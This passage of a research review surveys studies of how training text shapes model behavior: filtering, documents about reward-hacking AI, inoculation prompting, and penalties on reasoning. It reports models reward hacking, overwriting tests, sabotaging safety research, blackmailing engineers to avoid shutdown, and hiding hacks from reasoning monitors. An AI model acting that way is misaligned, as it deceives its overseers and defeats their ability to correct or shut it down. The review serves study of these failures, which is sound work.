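| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions, which explains its high rate. Leaving names out of the loss almost eliminated them from the model's answers, although training never penalized a name. The model learned to write "she" or "he" instead, but it also learned somewhat fewer facts than with the ordinary loss. In a test with offensive posts from Reddit, both versions recognized offensive text better and produced less of it than a model trained on the posts in the ordinary way.

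For fine-tuning, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which scores every token in a dataset for risk and leaves the highest-scoring share out of the loss.

A stricter method also hides the passage from the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They left medical tokens out of the loss or replaced them with a blank token. Both methods worked, but blanking was harder to undo by fine-tuning on medical text. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the ability took about four times as much of this text after blanking as after leaving the tokens out of the loss.

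A model may fail to recognize bad text if that text was hidden from it during training. Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest web pages raised compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, models that had seen blanks in place of medical text refused those questions about twice as often as models trained on everything, and they refused ordinary requests no more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell an unfamiliar subject from a familiar one, whereas offensive text uses familiar words in an offensive way. Insecure code is more like offensive text in this respect, because it combines ordinary commands in an unsafe way.

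Masking or blanking the insecure function might not stop the model from writing warnings. The words "DO NOT USE" would still count toward the loss, so the model could learn to put them on its answers, followed by whatever code it would otherwise have written. A developer could leave the label out of the loss too. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) instead puts the habit to use, training a model to insert a special token that a filter can detect whenever it writes something harmful. The training keeps the model's predictions after that token close to those of the original model, to avoid making the harmful text more likely.

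The simplest remedy for a tutorial may be to rewrite it to explain the flaw without printing the function. Maini and colleagues similarly rewrote harmful web pages as explanations of the risks. Adding the rewritten pages to the safest ones lowered the model's compliance with harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding refusals lowered it further to 25.1%, and adding essays on why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. All of the added material names harmful conduct, and much of it condemns that conduct, yet each addition made the model less likely to assist with it.

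## Does writing about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

Like the old signs at the Petrified Forest, essays about the dangers of AI and stories about murderous computers condemn misconduct while presenting it as typical. Experiments suggest that training a model on text about misbehaving AI can make it behave worse, especially late in training, and that text about well-behaved AI improves behavior by a larger amount and for longer. Nobody has directly tested whether condemning the misbehavior helps.

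### The hypothesis and the Sydney chatbot

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users don't want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (Turner, 2025) hypothesizes that predictions of misalignment can help cause it. For example, training a model on an essay predicting that advanced AI will have bad goals would make the model more likely to develop such goals.

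Some readers objected that a capable AI would find out about deception anyway. Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that the danger is that training on text in which AI deceives people might strengthen whatever inside the model produces deception, not that the model learns what deception is. Turner has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

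People worried about this before Turner named it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and tried to manipulate users, and the conversations spread across the web. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, repeats an earlier warning that every article and post about Sydney would make the character available to future models. A follow-up from 2024 reports that people had since encountered Sydney-like characters in several models. The most striking example came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had pretrained but not yet turned into an assistant.

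These are anecdotes, and people could get a model to play the character by naming it. A model can play Sydney on request, as it can play Hamlet, without behaving that way when nobody asks. The coverage also reproduced many of Sydney's words, so a model could have imitated them without inferring anything from descriptions of AI.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training a model on documents that describe reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, generated two large sets of fictional documents, one in which Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and one in which it never does and cares most about what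 the user wants.

Researchers trained models further on documents about either a Claude that reward hacks or a Claude that doesn't, then gave them tasks that invite shortcuts, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. In each of two other models, one of the sets didn't have the expected effect.

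Both sets use words connected with reward hacking about equally often, so naming the act cannot easily explain their opposite effects. The experiment is close to a training version of the comparison between "Coding assistants often delete failing tests" and "Coding assistants almost never delete failing tests". But besides making hacking seem common, the documents about a Claude that hacks present it as the most efficient way to earn reward, and reward as what Claude wants most. The park sign did not claim that stealing wood pays well or that the reader is the sort of person who steals.

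Naming the behavior may have had a smaller effect. The documents about a Claude that never hacks made the largest model hack less, but also made it reason about maximizing its reward more often, in 2.2% of responses rather than 0.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents that present following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward.

The documents about an honest Claude describe it rather than argue against hacking, so the experiment cannot show what disapproval adds.

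Most of the harm disappeared when the researchers gave the models more realistic training as assistants. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded their code, already rare at 0.09% of cases, fell to about zero. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some small enough to be due to chance. The benefit of the honest-Claude documents lasted through reinforcement learning but not through fine-tuning on example conversations.

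A further test suggests that later training can hide an effect without removing it. Hu and colleagues first trained the models to be helpful, after which they all showed little reward-seeking reasoning. They then rewarded both honest and hacked solutions. The models that had earlier learned about a Claude that hacks went back to reasoning about reward much more often than the others.

### Adding and removing text about AI

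In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text from the start of training. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the others, they added generated documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text when they were spread throughout training, but for some models they were added only at the very end.

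The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas with two options, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents covered about two-thirds of the dilemmas, and the researchers held back the rest. They also tested the models again after post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

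| Training text | Covered dilemmas | Held-back dilemmas | Covered dilemmas after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The researchers presented every dilemma with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text favored one answer position the most, which could have pulled its score toward 50% and widened the gap between it and the filtered model. The rise from 45% to 51% is also weak evidence of harm, since the same model showed no rise on the held-back dilemmas. But a preference for one position cannot explain the rates of 74% and 68%, which the documents added at the end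 produced with about a tenth as much text.

The timing also mattered after post-training. Compared with the ordinary model, the model trained on text about misaligned AI only at the end still made bad choices more often, but the one trained on it throughout made them less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. They did only one training run for each mixture, so this reversal needs to be replicated. Their post-training also dealt mainly with toxic content and misuse rather than the deception and power-seeking in the dilemmas. Training against those directly might remove more of the effect.

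The benefit of aligned examples lasted through post-training and a further round of harmless training on code and multiple-choice questions. But the examples did not consistently protect the models when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. After this fine-tuning, all the models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

### Whose disapproval the model learns

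Tice and colleagues also did not vary whether their documents condemned misbehavior. Their instructions for generating the documents asked for a description of what the AI did, why it preferred that, and why it would not do the alternative, but did not ask for criticism of a bad choice.

Filtering the pretraining text removed real warnings about AI, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. But the filter was a list of keywords that flagged 9% of the text, including a news report about military ethics and a robot that finds land mines. The drop could be due to removing the warnings, the science fiction or the ordinary news.

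The documents about aligned AI are better evidence on whether naming a behavior makes it more likely. Many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, so they mention misbehavior often, yet they reduced it more than anything else in the experiment.

Disapproval from a human narrator might do much less. Take the sentence "The AI deceived its testers, and the engineers were horrified." Training on it makes a model better at predicting that an AI will deceive and that engineers will be horrified. When the model later writes as an AI, it is playing the character who deceived. A park visitor, by contrast, can apply to themselves both the message that other visitors steal and the message that visitors shouldn't.

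If so, the disapproval should work better when it comes from the AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant resists a temptation, such as sabotaging a competing AI. This lowered its rate of misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed good conduct, so the reasoning seems to have caused the larger drop. However, the examples were an assistant's own replies rather than text about AI.

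A direct test would add a paragraph of disapproval to the documents about misaligned AI. In one version a human commentator would condemn the AI's choice, and in another the AI would come to regret it. If only the second version reduced the trained model's misaligned choices, the effect would depend on who disapproves.

### Similar people or a shared label

People infer from descriptive norms what others in their position do. A model may instead learn how characters labeled "AI" tend to behave. This fits the persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes as the view that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that the finished assistant inherits traits from them.

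Results from Tice and colleagues partly support the label account. After post-training, adding the words "You are an AI assistant" raised the rate of misaligned choices on the held-back dilemmas from 29% to 39% in the model trained on ordinary web text, but only from 25% to 26% in the filtered model, whose training data contained little about AI. However, the rate stayed at 19% in the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI, where it should have risen most if the label account were right.

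Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to depend partly on the name.

Text about people should distinguish between the two accounts. If a model learns only what each label predicts, text about dishonest people should change what it expects of people but not how it behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI users' usual motives differently. The copy taught that users mostly exploit others inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

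But the model's own conduct also changed. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a lake that could sustain a catch of 10 tons each per month. When one of the five had learned about exploitative users, it took 23 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. The lake collapsed within 12 months in all 15 groups, compared with 1 of 15 when that agent had learned about helpful users. The lake also collapsed when the researchers suppressed descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so the agent had not simply copied bad assistants from the documents.

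The label account does not predict this. The agent may have learned something about how anyone behaves, or concluded that holding back is pointless among exploiters. Kumar and colleagues also trained the model on the misaligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues. Five of the 15 groups with that agent lasted the year, and the agent hardly ever planned to mislead anyone. In this setting, text about bad people did more damage than text about bad AI. But the AI documents cover topics such as deceiving developers, and their lessons may not carry over to fishing.

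The accounts also differ on how a model should respond to text about a rival company's cheating models. The text should make it cheat more if it learns from the label "AI", but have little effect if it learns mainly from its own name. People sometimes move away from the behavior of a group they dislike, as Biden supporters did when they read that Trump supporters refused to wear masks, but neither account gives a reason to expect this of a model unless the text contrasts the two companies. Researchers could test these predictions by replacing "Claude" with a rival's name in the documents from Hu and colleagues.

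### The case against filtering

In up to 96% of runs in fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributed the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

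The evidence for that diagnosis is indirect, because Anthropic has not reported training a model without the text. It better supports a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have) and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from training on the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

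Filtering adds little once a model has good examples. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding filtering to good examples lowered misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training, but afterward the combination did no better than good examples alone (16% against 13%). Models given good examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven general tests.

Filtering could also remove knowledge that people want AI systems to have. One reader of Turner's post hoped to use a slightly superhuman AI to align far more powerful ones, and did not see how it could without understanding how alignment fails. Tice and colleagues make an exception for some details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these details could help a model work out when someone is watching.

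*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* instead proposes attaching first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents, so that the judgments are written in the voice the assistant will later use.

Turner added a note to the post saying that AI pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of training tokens. Another reader pointed out that if ordinary web text does make models dangerous, developers need to know, and they can't find out unless somebody writes about misaligned AI.

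## What happens when training forbids an act and rewards it

A coding assistant's prompt may forbid code that recognizes the tests, while the program that scores its answers checks only whether the tests pass. If the assistant writes such code and gets full marks, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to do so again under the same prompt. The assistant therefore learns to act against an instruction, and what it learns can persist after the developer removes the rule.

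In most experiments, models misbehave less after training if the training prompt permitted the act than if it didn't mention the act or only described it. There is much less evidence that forbidding the act is worse than not mentioning it.

### Why permission might help

Inoculation prompting means training a model on unwanted behavior under a prompt that asks for or permits it, then leaving that prompt out when people use the model. Suppose a developer has a set of answers that pass the tests by cheating, and the model's choice between cheating and honest code comes down to one token. The developer could train the model on the same answers under three different prompts:

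| Prompt during training | Chance of cheating before training | Loss | Push on the cheating token's score | Change needed to reach 99% cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your code only needs to pass these tests" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| No mention of cheating | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| "Do not write code that recognizes the tests" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 7.5 |

The loss is −log p and the push is 1 − p, as in the insecure-function example. The last column shows how much training must raise the cheating token's raw score relative to the honest token's.

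When the prompt allows cheating, the model already cheats most of the time, so training has little to change. If the prompt forbids it, training has to overcome the instruction, which it could do by making the model ignore that one instruction, ignore instructions in general, or cheat whatever the prompt says. All three changes lower the loss, but the last two would also affect conversations unrelated to these tests.

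In reinforcement learning, the prohibition also delays the problem, because the scorer can't reward cheating until the model cheats. If the rule prevents all cheating, the scorer never rewards it. At first, the model cheats in only one attempt in 20 under the prohibition, compared with 16 in 20 under permission. But if training continues until the model almost always cheats, the score has to change more than twice as much under the prohibition as under permission.

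Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a rough formula for how much of the behavior remains when the training prompt is gone:

$$\text{increase without the prompt} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

T\* is the level of the behavior that training rewards, T_s is its level under the training prompt before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. If training rewards cheating every time, T\* is 1, and cheating on ordinary prompts rises by 0.2k after training with permission and by 0.95k after training with the prohibition.

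Training with no message raises cheating from 0.3 to 1, and the full increase of 0.7 carries over to use because the prompt is the same. So the formula predicts that training with the prohibition will lead to more cheating than training with no message only if k is above about 0.74. In a small test, Wichers and colleagues found that k was close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes, but they requested traits such as playfulness and brevity rather than forbidding them. The formula also can't be exact, since with k at 1 it would give a cheating rate of 1.25 after training with the prohibition, which is impossible.

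### Fine-tuning on bad examples

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated by returning the expected answer to a visible test. For some copies, they added an instruction that the code should pass only that test. They then tested every copy without the instruction. Copies trained with two of the four permissive instructions they tried wrote correct solutions more often than the model had before training. These copies had probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat.

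Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. Leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for a general solution only at test time also worked much worse.

The method also reduced three other unwanted behaviors: relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing toxic replies. But small changes in wording could make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

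Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it under the same title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish math answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the sentence only to the prompts for the Spanish answers produced a model that reliably answered in French.

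The same researchers also tested inoculation on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated those harmful answers, but the models still wrote insecure code when that line was removed.

These experiments compare prompts that permit or request the act with no instruction and with irrelevant instructions. Their main comparisons do not include training under a prohibition, so they show that a permissive prompt can help but do not show that a prohibition does harm.

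### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made the more direct comparison in 2025 by training models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop this wider misbehavior. Prompts that presented cheating as more clearly wrong made the wider misbehavior worse. A later attempt failed to reproduce that last effect using fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

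In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the comparison between permission and an ordinary prompt on Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, adapted from problems Zhong and colleagues used to measure cheating. The system prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran and returning the expected answers directly. One permissive version added that the model's only goal was to make the grading script pass. Another asked it to cheat whenever possible, because this would help the developers find weaknesses in their tests.

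The researchers then looked for misbehavior unrelated to code. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. They combined the results with eight ratings from simulated conversations into a misbehavior score from 0 to 1. Five training runs with the ordinary prompt produced models that cheated nearly every time and scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the permissive prompts also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

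The ordinary prompt in this experiment mentions cheating almost neutrally. Both kinds of prompt named the same acts, so naming them cannot explain the difference. But the experiment did not include a prompt that forbade cheating or one that didn't mention it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, did not find the same benefit. In their ordinary prompt, they described the ways to cheat and asked the models not to use them, but most of the models learned to use them anyway. Asking the models to cheat led to the highest average rate of wider misbehavior, the opposite of what inoculation should do. However, misbehavior was rare in all but one of the tests and the margins of error were wide, so they draw no firm conclusion. Their results do show that forbidding cheating while rewarding it in training doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned.

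### Changing the prompt between answering and training

During reinforcement learning, a permissive prompt makes the model cheat more. Recontextualization (Azarbal et al., 2025) avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them as if the prompt had been permissive.

In the earlier example, only one answer in 20 would cheat, because the model wrote them all under the prohibition. If the scorer rewarded the cheating answer, the model would train on it with the permissive prompt, where its loss is 0.22 instead of 3.00, so the reward would do less to teach the model to disobey. The model would also train on the honest answers with the permissive prompt, which could teach it to write honest code even when it is allowed to cheat.

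As Tan and colleagues report, Azarbal and colleagues found that the method can reduce the exploitation of flawed scoring. In a separate study, they found that removing the context that explained a behavior, then training on that behavior, increased reward hacking. Both results suggest that the prompt attached to an answer during training matters, even when the answer stays the same.

### The size of the change and the meaning of the act

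Permission could help simply because training then has to change the model less. It could also help by changing what cheating implies about the model. An assistant that cheats when asked to is being obedient, but one that cheats after being told not to is breaking a rule, and training it to do that could also give it other traits of a rule-breaker.

The best evidence that size matters is that prompts which produced more of the unwanted behavior before training usually prevented more of it afterward. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes a related method that uses no permissive wording. During training, the developer attaches a small set of extra parameters that already produce the unwanted behavior. According to the paper, this method suppresses the behavior more strongly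 than prompts do, so explicit permission is apparently not essential.

But the size of a prompt's effect before training doesn't fully explain how well it works as an inoculation. In the study by Wichers and colleagues, some prompts made the model agree with wrong answers about equally often before training, yet differed greatly in how well they prevented that agreement after training. In another test, a prompt containing one example of cheating did not make the model cheat before training but still worked well as an inoculation. The second result is weaker evidence, because the probability of cheating could have risen without any cheating appearing in the samples. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, for example, would cut the loss from 13.8 to 6.9.

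A stronger objection comes from a second experiment by Jose and Stastny. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described hacking more favorably, even when challenged, and learned to cheat sooner. If only the size of the change mattered, a model already more inclined to cheat should not have developed more misbehavior beyond cheating than the others did. But its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without the documents.

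This result also rules out the simplest version of the character-based explanation, since a model that approved of cheating should have had no reason to connect it with being bad. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened a connection between cheating and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining. The model's stated opinion may have changed more easily than that connection.

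Their clearest evidence that meaning matters comes from another set of documents, which described models that reward hack as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After reading these documents and then learning to cheat, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had a comparable effect alone. The effect of learning to cheat on the model's other behavior therefore depended on what the model had learned to associate with cheating.

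Tan and colleagues propose that a prompt can "explain away" the apparent malice in a set of examples. If the prompt already describes the assistant as evil, training on insecure code puts less pressure on the model to change its character in general. On this account, the prompt only has to make the act unsurprising, not innocent, which is why a sentence calling the assistant malicious can work as well as one permitting the act.

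A direct test would compare two prompts under which the model is initially equally likely to cheat. One could permit cheating, and the other could forbid it but include several examples of earlier answers that cheated. If the model cheated 80% of the time under both, the initial loss would be 0.22 for each. If training with the second prompt then led to more misbehavior, that would be evidence that breaking the rule matters in addition to the size of the change.

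Part of the apparent benefit may come simply from the mismatch between the prompts used in training and in testing. A model trained with any distinctive prompt may tie everything it learns to that prompt, and so show less of it when the prompt is missing. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports this effect across seven versions of the method. Varying the wording of the prompts restored the wanted behavior but also some of the unwanted behavior. The mismatch can't account for the whole benefit, because irrelevant prompts also create one, yet they worked much worse in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

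### How easily the behavior returns

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models looked safe in standard tests but gave harmful answers when given the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

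As a result, a later prohibition can backfire in a new way. Suppose a developer trains a model with "Please cheat on the tests" and then releases it with "Please do not cheat on the tests". The second prompt shares most of its words with the one the model learned to cheat under. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version of the method that marks the training prompts with an invented word. Negating the prompt often still brought out misaligned behavior, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

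Related words had a clearer effect. Without any cue, the models in that study had a misalignment score of 0.21 on one set of tests. The score rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox (an isolated test environment), 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation, and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Developers use some of these words, so an ordinary description of a test environment could trigger the behavior.

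Similar wording only partly explains why some prompts bring the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produced in Qwen2.5 models, and found that prompts brought the behavior back more strongly when they put the model in a state close to its state during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity of words or meaning, but the correlation does not show that the internal state causes the behavior.

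Inoculation also seems to make some models, but not others, more likely to obey open requests for the bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues found an increase in two of six models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more when asked to and complied more often with other harmful requests. In the test with toxic replies, however, the inoculated model was less toxic even when asked to be mean.

One possible remedy is to add the permissive prompt to only part of the bad data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports 36 comparisons. In all of them, this led to less unwanted behavior under prompts that did not ask for it, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

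Conditional misbehavior also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. A fair comparison is therefore between inoculation and other ways of handling bad data, many of which can also leave misbehavior that standard tests miss.

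### A penalty on mentioning the act

Developers can also try to discourage an act by lowering the score when a model's written reasoning mentions it, but the highest score may then go to doing the act without mentioning it. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if the reasoning reveals a shortcut. A model that can't solve the problem without a shortcut gets 0 for an honest failure, 0.5 for a shortcut it mentions and 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention.

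Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which such a penalty reached the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

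None of these percentages measures how often the model hacked. The 61% is a drop in the use of certain words, and the other two are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. The number of silent hacks would have more than tripled if the total number of hacks had stayed the same, and it would still have increased if the total had fallen by less than about 69%.

There was no sign that cheating fell. Solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. This estimate is rough, because a suspicious feature is not always a hack, but it shows that treating the 61% drop as a drop in cheating would be misleading.

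In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because the quoted passage gives no corresponding figure for the second run, and training that rewards successful shortcuts could make them more common by itself. The penalty reduced talk about shortcuts, which it directly punished, but there is no sign that it reduced the shortcuts themselves.

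It matters when a model leaves its hacks out of its reasoning, because people who monitor the model can read that reasoning to find shortcuts the scorer missed. If they had relied on this model to mention its hacks, they would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than a third after it.
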